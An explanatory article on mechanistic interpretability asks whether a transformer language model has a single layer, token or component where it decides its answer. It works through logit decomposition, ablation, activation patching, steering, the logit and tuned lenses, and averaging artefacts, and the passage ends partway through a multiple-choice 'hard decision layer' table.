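# Whether a language model has a single place where it decides its answer

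## What happens inside a language model before it answers, and what could count as the place where it decides?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A short final step turns those scores into one token, and the computation runs again on the longer text. Most current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, each with many small components working in parallel. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how such networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers in the field often report that a model "decides" or "commits" at one particular layer, at one token of the prompt or in a small group of components. Such a place would be a decision locus, meaning a single layer, token position or component at which the network selects one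 answer over its rivals. A decision locus would be useful because an observer could watch it to learn an answer before the text appears, or alter it to change the answer, but it is far from obvious that language models contain one.

### One prompt, step by step

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" to study how a model retrieves knowledge. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens. Common words usually get one token each, while a rare name like "Colosseum" may take several. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a vector (list of numbers) with hundreds of entries in small models and far more in large ones. From then on, each token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it.

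Each layer adds to the state in two steps. First, its attention heads move information from one position to another. A head at the final position (the word "of") computes a query vector from the state there, compares it with a key vector at that position and at every earlier one, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average the value vectors from those positions, and adds a transformed version of the average to the state at "of". This brings information about the Colosseum to the end of the prompt. Next, the feed-forward block processes each position separately. It expands the state into a larger set of units, applies a nonlinear function to each unit, and projects the result back down before adding it to the state. Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, has 36 layers with 32 heads each, so 1,152 heads and 36 feed-forward blocks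 add to the state at "of" before the model produces a word.

After the last layer, the model uses only the state vector at "of" to predict the next token. It rescales that vector (the final normalisation) and takes its dot product with each vocabulary token's output vector. The resulting scores, called logits, are converted into probabilities by the softmax function. A sampler then picks a token. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable one; otherwise, it draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities.

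### The answer is a sum

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the residual stream as simply the original embedding plus the outputs of all previous layers. A later layer can cancel what an earlier one wrote, but only by adding its negative. So the final state at "of" is

$$x = e + \sum_i a_i + \sum_l m_l$$

where $e$ is the embedding of "of", the $a_i$ are the outputs of all the attention heads and the $m_l$ are the outputs of the feed-forward blocks. Suppose the two candidate answers are "Italy" and "Spain". Write $w$ for the difference between their output vectors (with the constant parts of the normalisation folded in) and $\rho$ for the number by which the normalisation divides the state. Then the margin between the two answers is

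$$\text{logit(Italy)} - \text{logit(Spain)} = \frac{w \cdot e + \sum_i w \cdot a_i + \sum_l w \cdot m_l}{\rho}$$

Each term is one component's direct contribution. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, checked this identity on Qwen3-4B, and the sum of the terms agreed with the model's own margin to within 0.045 nats on average. (A nat is a unit of log-probability. A margin of 2 nats makes one answer about seven times as likely as the other.)

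The question is hard mainly because the answer depends only on the total of the components' contributions, and adding them in a different order would not change that total. Nothing in the formula marks one contribution as decisive. Because the layers run in order, one can still ask which component put the winning answer in the lead, but treating that component as the place where the model decides requires a further argument for why the order matters.

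The split into contributions is exact only if $\rho$ is held fixed at its value from that run, because $\rho$ depends on the whole state. Later outputs also depend on earlier ones, because each layer works from the state that earlier layers produced.

### A small example

The components in the table below are fictional, but they are based on the kinds that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia-2.8b, an older open model. Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of words associated with it, such as Italy and Rome. They do this whatever the question is. When a prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country, for example, a subject head still raises "basketball". Relation heads attend to "country of" and raise many countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. Feed-forward blocks at the final position raise many countries without favouring the correct one. Most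 of these mechanisms cannot do the task alone.

The values in the table are logits after division by the scale, and each component is numbered by its layer. For simplicity, no component reacts to the others.

| Component at "of" | Adds to Italy | Adds to Spain | Adds to margin | Running margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Head 10 (mixed) | 1.9 | 1.1 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
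| Head 14 (subject) | 1.1 | 0.2 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Feed-forward block 17 | 1.6 | 2.7 | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| Head 20 (subject) | 1.0 | 0.1 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Head 23 (mixed) | 1.5 | 0.8 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
| Total | 7.1 | 5.9 | +1.2 | |

Italy finishes 1.2 ahead of Spain, which gives it about 77% of the probability if these are the only two candidates. No head could put Italy ahead alone, because the embedding starts 1.0 in Spain's favour and the largest head adds 0.9. No head is indispensable either, since Italy would still lead by between 0.3 and 0.5 if any one of them were deleted. Head 20 puts Italy ahead for good, but only because of the layer it is in. If heads 10 and 20 swapped layers and kept their outputs, head 10 would put Italy ahead for good instead, and the total would be the same.

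A sum can also produce an answer that no single circuit could produce alone. Chughtai and colleagues give the toy example of a model that classifies numbers as divisible by 6 or not. One circuit adds 1 to "true" for multiples of 2, another adds 1 to "true" for multiples of 3, and a constant adds 1.5 to "false". For the number 12, "true" wins by 2 to 1.5. Both circuits are needed, because with only one of them "true" would lose by 1 to 1.5.

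A claim about where a model decides also needs to specify the alternatives, because a component's measured effect depends on the rival answer. Feed-forward block 17 raises both Italy and Spain, but it counts against Italy when Spain is the rival because it raises Spain more. If the rival were Rome, the same block would probably count strongly for Italy. Chughtai and colleagues make a similar criticism of a well-known circuit study in which a model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The study used the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" as its score, which isolates how the model gets the right name but leaves out how it got to a name at all.

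In real models, components do react to each other, so a component can affect the answer through later ones in ways the table doesn't show. Gao and Gao gave Qwen3-4B a dozen sentences with arbitrary labels (say "foo" after pleasant ones and "bar" after complaints) and had it label a new sentence. On these prompts, the correct label led by 0.68 nats. Attention heads in the last six layers directly contributed +0.66 of that, heads in layers 21 to 29 contributed +0.14, and the late feed-forward blocks subtracted 0.11. The last six layers therefore made the largest direct contribution, but their heads partly used information that the heads in layers 21 to 29 had already collected from the labelled examples. Measuring direct contributions attributes an effect to the last component that wrote it, while experiments that trace the effect back attribute it to its source, so the two methods can identify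 different layers and both be right.

### Three ways to interfere

A direct contribution is only a tally of what one part of the network added to the output. To find out what the network would have done otherwise, researchers have to change something inside it and run the rest of the computation.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with an uninformative value such as zero or the component's average output. The choice of replacement value can matter a lot. Gao and Gao kept only 67 heads they had identified, plus the late feed-forward blocks, and replaced every other head's output at the final position. When the replacements were averages over ordinary text, the correct label lost its lead, and a random set of heads did no worse than the chosen set. The same test distinguished good sets from random ones when they used averages over closely matched prompts instead. Ablating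 single heads had small effects, the largest of which reduced the margin of about 1.3 nats by 0.14.

Activation patching replaces a state in one run with the corresponding state from another. For example, one can run the model on "The Alhambra is in the country of", save the output of head 14, and insert it into the Colosseum run. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines the effect as the score of the normal run minus the score of the patched run. Suppose that each head's contribution in the table has the same size but the opposite sign on the Alhambra prompt, so that head 14 adds 0.9 in favour of Spain. Patching it lowers the margin by 1.8, from +1.2 to −0.6, and the answer becomes Spain. Deleting the same head did not change the answer, because deletion only removes support for Italy, while patching also adds support for Spain.

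Steering adds a vector to a state, for instance the typical difference between states on prompts about Spain and prompts about Italy. The vector's length needs justification because, just before the output step, a long enough vector in the right direction will change any transformer's answer. Gao and Gao limit the length to the difference between the model's own states on two matched prompts, and compare the effect with that of a random vector of equal length.

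### Four tests for a place of decision

Researchers who say that a model decides at a particular place usually have one of four tests in mind: readout, stability, control or bottleneck. They often don't distinguish between these tests, though each gives a different place in the small example.

A place passes the readout test if an observer can read the eventual answer from the state there. One common method, the logit lens, applies the model's own output step to an intermediate state. In the table, this means checking the sign of the running margin, because the normalisation divides by a positive number and can't change which of the two answers is ahead. Italy first leads after layer 14. A trained classifier, or probe, might find the answer much earlier. Chughtai and colleagues build on evidence that early feed-forward blocks add many facts about a subject to the state at its last token,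 before the network has processed which relation the prompt asks about. Italy could well be readable at the "Colosseum" tokens, along with Rome and many other facts. That would not show that the network had chosen Italy there, because the question comes later in the prompt.

A stricter test is stability, which requires the leading answer to stay the same from that layer on. In the table, Italy takes the lead at layer 14, loses it at layer 17 and regains it at layer 20, so layer 20 passes and layer 14 does not. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) uses this kind of test and calls the result a decision. It reports that in multiple-choice questions the ranking of the answer options settles at a fixed layer, and that the effect is sharper when the options are labelled with letters or ordinary numerals than with roman numerals.

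One can also apply the stability test across the tokens of a text instead of across layers. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a version of Qwen3-4B write several lines before giving a yes-or-no verdict, for example on whether a sum is even. At every token they compared the log-probability of continuing with "yes" and with "no". They define commitment as the first token at which the eventual answer leads by at least 2 nats and after which it never loses the lead. In their main conditions, this token came on average 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict. One can identify it only after seeing how the text ended.

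A place passes the control test if changing its state changes the answer. Under patching, head 10 passes, four layers before the logit lens shows Italy, and so do heads 14, 20 and 23. The states at the "Colosseum" tokens below layer 10 also pass, because replacing them turns the question into one about the Alhambra. So a place can pass even if it only supplies an input to the choice. A place can also fail the control test while passing the others. Zhang and colleagues could recover their yes-or-no score from a state at layer 21 with a simple linear formula (the correlation was about 0.95 within each main prompt format), but steering shifted the score without reliably flipping the model's written answer.

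The bottleneck test is the most demanding because it requires that no influence on the choice bypass the candidate place. We change something upstream and hold the candidate at its original value. If we put the Alhambra into the prompt but hold head 14 at its Colosseum output, the margin falls to −3.6, so Spain wins easily through the other heads. Holding any three of the four heads still leaves Spain ahead, and only holding all four blocks the change.

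Gao and Gao ran a related experiment with twenty heads that read from the labelled examples. In Qwen3-4B, they patched in the outputs of those heads from a prompt with the opposite answer, which reproduced about 60% of the difference between the two prompts. The rest came through other parts of the model. Comparable sets of twenty heads carried essentially all of the difference in SmolLM3-3B and roughly half in Llama-3.2-3B, two other small open models. Even in SmolLM3-3B, the heads were spread over several layers.

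### Uniqueness, and candidates that pass too easily

Passing one of these tests does not show that a place is the only one where the model decides, which takes separate evidence. In the example, four heads pass the control test, so a researcher who patched only head 14 would find a real effect but would be wrong to conclude that the decision happens only there. Barez and colleagues raise the same point about refusal, which means declining a request. Other researchers found a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing, but this does not show that the direction is the only internal representation of refusal, or a complete one. The survey adds that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time.

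Some candidates also pass for reasons that have nothing to do with how a particular model works. The sampler is the only part of the system that literally selects a token, but it does so by applying a simple rule to finished probabilities. Under greedy decoding, it picks the token that the network has already ranked highest. Under random sampling, it would output "Spain" about 23% of the time in the example, and only a random number separates those runs from the others. Restarting a greedy run from any point along its own text always produces the same answer, because the process is deterministic. As Zhang and colleagues point out, getting the same answer each time is therefore not evidence that the model committed to it early.

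The final logits always contain the result, so they pass all four tests in every language model, whatever the question. The final-position state just before the output step also passes all four, because the model computes the logits from that state alone.

The complete set of states at any layer is a less obvious case. Everything above a layer is computed from the states it passes up at all token positions, so replacing all of them with the states from the Alhambra run turns the rest of the computation into the Alhambra run. This is true at both layer 1 and layer 30, so it can't identify either as the place where the model decides. A milder version of the problem occurs in real experiments. Gao and Gao swapped the labels throughout a prompt, then patched the keys and values at the label tokens, at every layer, from the swapped prompt into the original. The patch reproduced the whole effect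 of the swap, 7.18 nats in Qwen3-4B. They note that this only checks the experimental code, because the two prompts differ nowhere else and the result would hold in any transformer. Narrower patches were more informative. In Qwen3-4B, patching only the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of the effect, while patching the keys of the eight heads that read the labels most sharply had a small effect in the opposite direction.

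The open question is whether any part of the network smaller than a whole layer and earlier than the final state counts as the place where the model decides its answer. To count, it must qualify because of what the trained network computes, and no other part of the network can qualify equally well.

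## Do answers form gradually across the layers?

Researchers often describe a language model's answer as a rough guess that improves with each layer. Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020) using GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers, a state of 1,600 numbers at each token position and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

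### The logit lens

To apply the lens, one runs the model on a text, saves the state $h_l$ at some token position after layer $l$, and puts it through the model's output step as if it were the final state:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U \, \text{Norm}(h_l)$$

Here Norm is the final normalisation and $W_U$ is the matrix that holds the output vectors. The model's last state, $h_L$, is $h_l$ plus the output $F_k$ of each later layer $k$, so the logit lens shows what the model would output if every layer after $l$ added zero.

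nostalgebraist applied it to a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "GPT-3, an", the leading tokens at some early layers were "enormous" and "massive", which are wrong (the text continues with "autoregressive") but sensible. After "aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" before it gave "oregressive". After "175", it gave "million" before the model settled on a comma, though the real text has "billion". In most cases the model's final choice was already near the top of the ranking by the middle layers. The usual course was nonsense, then words of the right type, then better guesses, though some of these stages were sometimes missing.

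The logit lens isn't guaranteed to work. As nostalgebraist points out, one could build a model that does the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates the state arbitrarily at every layer. Its answers would be identical, but the logit lens would show gibberish until the end. The lens works on GPT-2 because each layer adds to the state without replacing it, which tends to keep the meaning of each direction the same from layer to layer.

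The post also offers a reason why the network might work in small steps. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. If one layer makes some change with a weight of 1, the penalty is 1. Ten layers with weights of 0.1 can make the same total change with a penalty of only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Training should therefore favour spreading a computation over many layers. This explanation is plausible, but the post doesn't test it.

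In one of the post's examples, the answer doesn't form gradually. The prompt contains the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeats "when people say", so "plasma" is the obvious next word. GPT-2 predicts it, but "plasma" stays low in the ranking until the very last layers.

### Iterative inference

Iterative inference is the view that each layer makes a small revision to a running prediction. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, take the idea from earlier work on image classifiers and give a mathematical argument for it. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss (the penalty for a bad prediction) that would result from applying the output step to state $h$. If each layer's output is small, then to a first approximation

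$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_l) + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} F_k \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}$$

with the gradient in each term taken at the state that layer $k$ receives. Training lowers the left-hand side, so it encourages every layer to push the state in a direction that reduces the loss.

They checked this on Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, by measuring the cosine similarity between each layer's update and the gradient. A negative value means the update reduces the loss. At every layer, the similarity was negative at least 95% of the time. The values were small, never above 0.05 in magnitude, but far larger than chance would produce in a space with more than eight million dimensions.

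That number of dimensions is the size of the state multiplied by the length of the text, so each similarity covers about 2,000 token positions. A layer could make a large improvement at a few positions and do nothing useful at the rest, and the similarity would still be slightly negative. The measurement therefore supports the claim that every layer helps overall, but it can't show that the prediction for any one token improves at every layer.

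The same caution applies to a deletion experiment on this model. Belrose and colleagues removed each layer in turn and measured the loss over a large sample of text. Only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other made almost no difference. So no later layer is essential for predicting text in general. A particular answer might still depend heavily on one layer, because its effect would barely change an average over millions of tokens.

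### Where the logit lens fails

Belrose and colleagues also found that the logit lens works much less well on some other models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open imitation of GPT-3, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 for a sample text. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read. Taken at face value, these readings would suggest that the two models only repeat their input for most of their depth.

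Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, found the same effect in the early layers of Mamba, a recurrent network. They attribute it to Mamba's use of one matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, so that an almost unprocessed state decodes as the token it came from. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 also uses one matrix for both, and nostalgebraist found that its early layers almost never decode as the input token.

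The logit lens is also biased, in the sense that it favours some tokens at the expense of others whatever the text. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over a large body of text and compared them with the average of the model's final probabilities. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly a distribution $q$ stands in for a distribution $p$:

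$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

For example, if the model's final output gives Italy 77% and Spain 23%, and a lens gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.22 bits. For the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence between the lens's average prediction and the model's average final prediction was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the average final predictions of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times larger differ by only 0.0068 bits. Part of the change across layers in a logit-lens plot therefore comes from the lens's bias shrinking with depth and is unrelated to the prompt.

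### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for these problems by learning a translation for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

The vector $b_l$ represents what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens treats as zero. The matrix $A_l$ converts each direction at layer $l$ into the direction that has the same meaning at the final layer. Together they form an affine map, which can stretch, rotate, mix and shift the state but can't apply a nonlinear function to it.

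Belrose and colleagues trained the maps by adjusting $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's, while leaving the model unchanged. They did this for several families of models with up to 20 billion parameters. Because the target is the model's own output, right or wrong, training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model doesn't use. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens, and its predictions were closer to the final output. Perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) fell steadily with depth, and Paulo and colleagues later found the same in two recurrent networks, Mamba and RWKV.

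Belrose and colleagues then tested whether the lens relies on information that the model uses. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, they found the directions in the state whose removal most changed the lens's output. They then removed each direction from the model's own state, ran the remaining layers, and measured the change in the final output. Directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model (the rank correlation was 0.89), and no direction mattered only to the lens. In a related test on Pythia-160M, they replaced the values along the ten most important directions with those from another text. The outputs of the lens and the model tended to shift in similar ways, more so at later layers.

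These tests rule out a lens that relies on an irrelevant by-product of the text. They don't show that the model has already formed its prediction at that layer, because information that the model only later turns into a prediction would also pass. For example, if the state at layer 18 contains "the subject is in Rome" and a later layer uses this to produce "Italy", removing that information will harm both the lens's prediction and the model's.

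The choice of lens can reverse a result. Belrose and colleagues define a prompt's prediction depth as its stabilisation layer, the number of layers after which the leading token, as read by a given lens, stops changing. They expected prompts that Pythia-12B learned late in training to have a larger prediction depth. On a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation between prediction depth and how late a prompt was learned was +0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens, using the same model and prompts. The tuned lens gave a positive correlation on all eleven tasks they report, so it is probably the better instrument. Still, a stabilisation layer depends on the lens as well as the model.

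### Readable before it is computed

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) gives layer-by-layer figures for both lenses on GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers numbered 0 to 11, using 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia articles. Top-1 accuracy is the share of positions at which the highest-scoring token is the actual next token. The last column gives the share of positions for which that layer is the first where the tuned lens scores the right token highest.

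| State after | Logit lens, top-1 | Tuned lens, top-1 | First right here (tuned lens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Layer 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 6.2% |
| Layer 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% | 1.4% |
| Layer 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% | 3.4% |
| Layer 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% | 6.0% |
| Layer 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% | 3.7% |
| Layer 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 3.0% |

The tuned lens and the logit lens agree at the final layer because there is nothing left to translate. Before that, the tuned lens is 2.8 to 8.2 percentage points ahead. According to Balogh, it corrects the logit lens's underestimates in the early layers, but the gap can also be interpreted another way.

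The first row shows the embedding, where no layer has run and the state contains only the current token and its position. The tuned lens is still right 3.5% of the time. The model can't have predicted anything yet, so this accuracy must come from the lens, which has presumably learned which tokens tend to follow which.

The same thing can happen at any depth. Suppose that at layer 12 the state at the end of the Colosseum prompt contains "something in Rome" and "a country comes next", and that the feed-forward block at layer 17 turns these into "Italy". The lens for layer 12 was trained on many similar states, for which the model usually went on to output "Italy". Its matrix can therefore learn to map "Rome" plus "country" to a high score for "Italy". "Italy" will then be readable five layers before the network has produced it, because the lens has computed the step that the network performs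 at layer 17. Training the lens on the model's own output doesn't prevent this, because that training rewards predicting the output early.

There is a limit to this, because an affine map can't do much computation. If the lens can read an answer, the state must contain something close to it. But neither lens measures when the network settles on an answer. A tuned lens measures how well an affine map can forecast the output from the state, so its readout onset (the first layer at which a method can read the eventual answer) tends to be too early to show when the model has computed the answer. The logit lens measures how far the answer is already written in the output format, so it can miss an answer that is present in some other form.

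What the early layers appear to predict depends heavily on the choice of lens. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four open models. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the leading tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, such as "the" and "of", compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions. Around 80% of these early leading tokens had changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models first make statistical guesses and then refine them. With the logit lens, however, rare tokens dominated the early layers. They attribute this to the logit lens's failure to decode early states, which is probably right.

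But a tuned lens would show "the" in the early layers even if the model made no guess. If a state held no information about the next token, training could at best teach the lens to ignore the state and output the overall token frequencies, so a very common token such as "the" would always rank first.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the lens itself creates the pattern by retraining it with the weight of "the" in the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top-ranked token in the early layers, so it is unlikely that the lens favours "the" merely because "the" dominates its training. This is weaker evidence that the model itself is guessing "the". The other frequent words kept their full weight, and a lens that raises their scores might also raise the score of "the", since it works through the model's own output vectors. They also show that the lens's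 average probability for each token matches the model's final average, but a lens trained to imitate the final output should have that property whatever the state contains. The early states do carry little usable information about the next token, but it is doubtful that the default reading should be called a guess by the model.

This also affects the finding that easy words come early. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3-8B, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. If the lens shows "the" for most prompts in the early layers, it will match the answer immediately, by coincidence, whenever the answer is "the". Gupta and colleagues found a similar order when they used the last time that a token entered the top ranks, which is a better measure. As a check, they also report how often the early top token matches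 the final prediction, but they measured those match rates with the same lens.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on a lens

Interventions avoid these problems because they test what the later layers do with a state. Gupta and colleagues ran one on Pythia-6.9B, using multiple-choice questions with the options A to D and a sentiment task with the options "positive" and "negative". The tuned lens suggested that the model first ranks all the valid options at the top and only later picks one. To test this, they took the state at the answer position from a sentiment prompt and inserted it at the same layer into a run on a multiple-choice question.

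When they did this in the early layers, the model still answered with a letter. When they did it in later layers, it answered "positive" or "negative", which makes no sense as a reply to the question. So from some layer on, the inserted state determines the kind of answer, and the remaining layers can no longer restore the right kind from the rest of the prompt. In GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2-7B, the change came at about the layer where the tuned lens ranked all the valid options highest. In Llama 3-8B it did not, apparently because the lens also ranked near-misses such as "neutral" or a lower-case letter among the top tokens. This is good evidence that layers at different depths do some different work, but it concerns the set of options and provides little evidence about when the model settles on B over C.

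Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied Llama 3.1 70B mostly by skipping layers, which means passing a layer's input on unchanged. They measured how much this altered what each later layer added. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed the later layers' outputs considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, though it affected the final prediction about as much, so the late layers mostly work independently of each other. When they skipped a layer only at earlier token positions, skipping one in the second half hardly affected later positions, apart from some layers at the very top.

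They conclude that the second half of the model mostly refines the prediction of the current token. Logit lens results also support this. At about the same depth, the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the final output starts to fall, and the overlap between their top five tokens starts to rise sharply. This suggests that answers form gradually mainly in the second half, where many layers each add a largely independent adjustment to the total. The first half mostly gathers and combines information, and the lens shows little convergence there.

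There is less evidence from single prompts, but it supports the same conclusion. In Llama 3.1 8B, Csordás and colleagues replaced the state at one input token with an uninformative average, layer by layer, and measured how much the answer changed. For a basic arithmetic problem, replacing any input token's state affected the answer until about the middle of the network and had little effect after that. Up to that point, later layers still used the numbers in the problem, so any answer that a trained lens reads earlier would have to be a prediction from incomplete inputs.

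Most of the results for Llama 3.1 70B come from only 10 maths word problems. The results from skipping layers use the largest effect over all positions and prompts, so a single unusual position can determine a value. Csordás and colleagues used the largest effect because some late layers might matter only rarely. However, they report similar patterns in other Llama models and in Qwen.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether harder problems use more layers. Gupta and colleagues say that they do. In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of a three-token fact such as "New York City" emerged at around layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12, which fits, since the ending is easy to predict from the beginning. These averages include only correct answers. Among wrong answers, multi-token answers took no more layers than single-token ones. Csordás and colleagues found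 no shift towards later layers for harder maths problems or for questions that take more reasoning steps.

Both findings could be right because they rest on different measures. Gupta and colleagues measured the earliest layer at which a trained lens can decode a token, which depends on how predictable the token is. Csordás and colleagues measured which layers affect the computation at later positions. "York" after "New" can be decoded early because it is predictable, but the model may well run the same computation in the same layers whether or not a token is predictable.

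The architecture also affects how smooth the readings look. In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) trained a standard transformer and one with narrower middle layers, each with about two billion parameters, on the same amount of text. The narrower model was slightly better at predicting text. Under the logit lens, its predictions also changed more gradually across the middle layers, then rapidly in the final ones. Since two models can predict text about equally well while their readings change differently across the layers, the task alone doesn't determine the pattern.

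### The averaging problem

Most of the curves above are averages over many prompts, and an average can be smooth even when the curve for each prompt is not. The table gives invented probabilities of the eventual answer after each of five layers. For prompts A to D, the probability jumps from 5% to 95% in one step, at different layers. For prompt E, it rises evenly.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
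|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 5% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Prompt B | 5% | 5% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Prompt C | 5% | 5% | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| Prompt D | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| **Average of A to D** | 5% | 27.5% | 50% | 72.5% | 95% |
| Prompt E | 5% | 27.5% | 50% | 72.5% | 95% |

The average of the four abrupt prompts is identical to the gradual one. At layer 3 it is 50%, but not one of the four prompts is anywhere near 50% there. In general, if every prompt jumps from probability $a$ to probability $b$ at its own layer, the average at layer $l$ is

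$$a + (b - a)\,F(l)$$

where $F(l)$ is the share of prompts that have jumped by layer $l$. The curve then describes how the jumps are spread over the layers, and contains no information about how gradual any of them is.

This problem is clearest with top-1 accuracy. At each layer the leading token is either right or wrong, so a single position can only switch abruptly, and only the count over many positions can rise smoothly. In Balogh's figures, at every layer from the embedding to the last, the leading token becomes correct for the first time at some positions. The accuracy curve would therefore look much the same whether the probabilities at each position changed suddenly or gradually.

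Those figures also show that progress is less steady than the curve suggests. The tuned lens ranks the right token first at some layer for 47% of positions, but the model's final prediction is right for only 39%. So at about 8% of positions, the right token ranked first at some layer but not at the end. At 3.0% of positions, the right token ranks first for the first time in the last layer, but accuracy rises by only 1.7 points there, so at least 1.3% of positions must go from right to wrong in that layer.

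Even when averaged over many prompts, accuracy doesn't always rise through the layers. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM and GPT-Neo models prompts whose worked examples had wrong labels. The tuned lens was more accurate at an intermediate layer than the model's final output was, so the later layers made the answers worse on average.

A better statistic measures the change within each prompt before averaging. Wu and colleagues do something similar by taking the KL divergence between the logit-lens distributions at adjacent layers, averaged over the two directions. In the invented example, if we treat each distribution as the answer against everything else, the average step is about 0.66 nats for the abrupt prompts and 0.17 for the gradual one, so the statistic distinguishes them. But the logit lens introduces its own errors. Belrose and colleagues found that the format of the state often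 changes sharply at the last layer, so some of the rapid change that Wu and colleagues see near the end could come from the state moving into the output format rather than from a change of answer.

### What holds for a single prompt

The final margin is always the sum of the layers' contributions, so support trivially accumulates over the layers on every prompt, even if one layer supplies nearly all of it.

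Provisional answers also occur on individual prompts. In nostalgebraist's plots of particular sentences, one token ranks first for some layers before another replaces it, and the top token's logit tended to rise steadily as the model converged on a good guess. This is the most direct evidence that single answers can form gradually, but it comes from a few passages of text and one family of models. The lens also has known faults, though it works reasonably well on GPT-2.

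However, the answer appears at different layers for different prompts. "Plasma" appeared only in the last layers of the largest GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues show that Pythia-12B reaches high confidence at early layers on the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, which it has probably memorised. In Balogh's examples from GPT-2 Small, "Lincoln" is the top prediction after "Abraham" from layer 0, while a prompt about the speed of light reaches "second" only at layer 11.

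Several popular claims hold only for averages so far, including that perplexity falls steadily with depth, that accuracy rises smoothly, and that function words tend to appear before content words. Balogh calls layers 7 to 9 of GPT-2 Small a "decision" phase because accuracy rises fastest there, at 5 to 6 points per layer. More predictions become correct in those layers than in others, but many become correct earlier or later.

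So it remains unclear whether the typical answer forms gradually or in a sudden jump. To find out, one would record, for each prompt, the margin between the answer and its closest rival at every layer, and report how much of the total change happens in the largest single step. Tracking only which token leads can't distinguish the two. In another of Balogh's examples, "moon" overtakes "planet" at the feed-forward block of layer 10, but it could have jumped ahead there or been gaining for many layers.

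## Is there one layer at which the answer arrives?

Two papers from 2026 report that an answer appears within a single layer, and that in a given model it is nearly always the same layer. If they are right, averages over ordinary text look smooth even though the underlying change is much sharper, and this layer is a serious candidate for the place where the model decides its answer.

### A jump in multiple-choice questions

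*The Hard Decision Layer* reports tests of four instruction-tuned models, with two to eight billion parameters, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, QASC requires combining several facts, MMLU-Pro covers academic subjects, and SuperGPQA contains graduate-level questions. Each model answered 100 questions from each set. Every question had four options, labelled A to D, and the models were prompted to reply with only the letter.

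The method applies the logit lens at the final position after every layer and ranks the four letters by their logits. For each layer, it then averages the rank of the model's eventual choice over the 100 questions. Rank 1 means that this letter already had the highest logit, and a random order would give an average of 2.5. The "hard decision layer" is the layer at which the average rank improves most.

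| Model | Layers | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy at the jump | Final accuracy | Share of remaining improvement in that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 25 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 94–99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 18 (23 on SuperGPQA) | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 44–69% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 54–68% |
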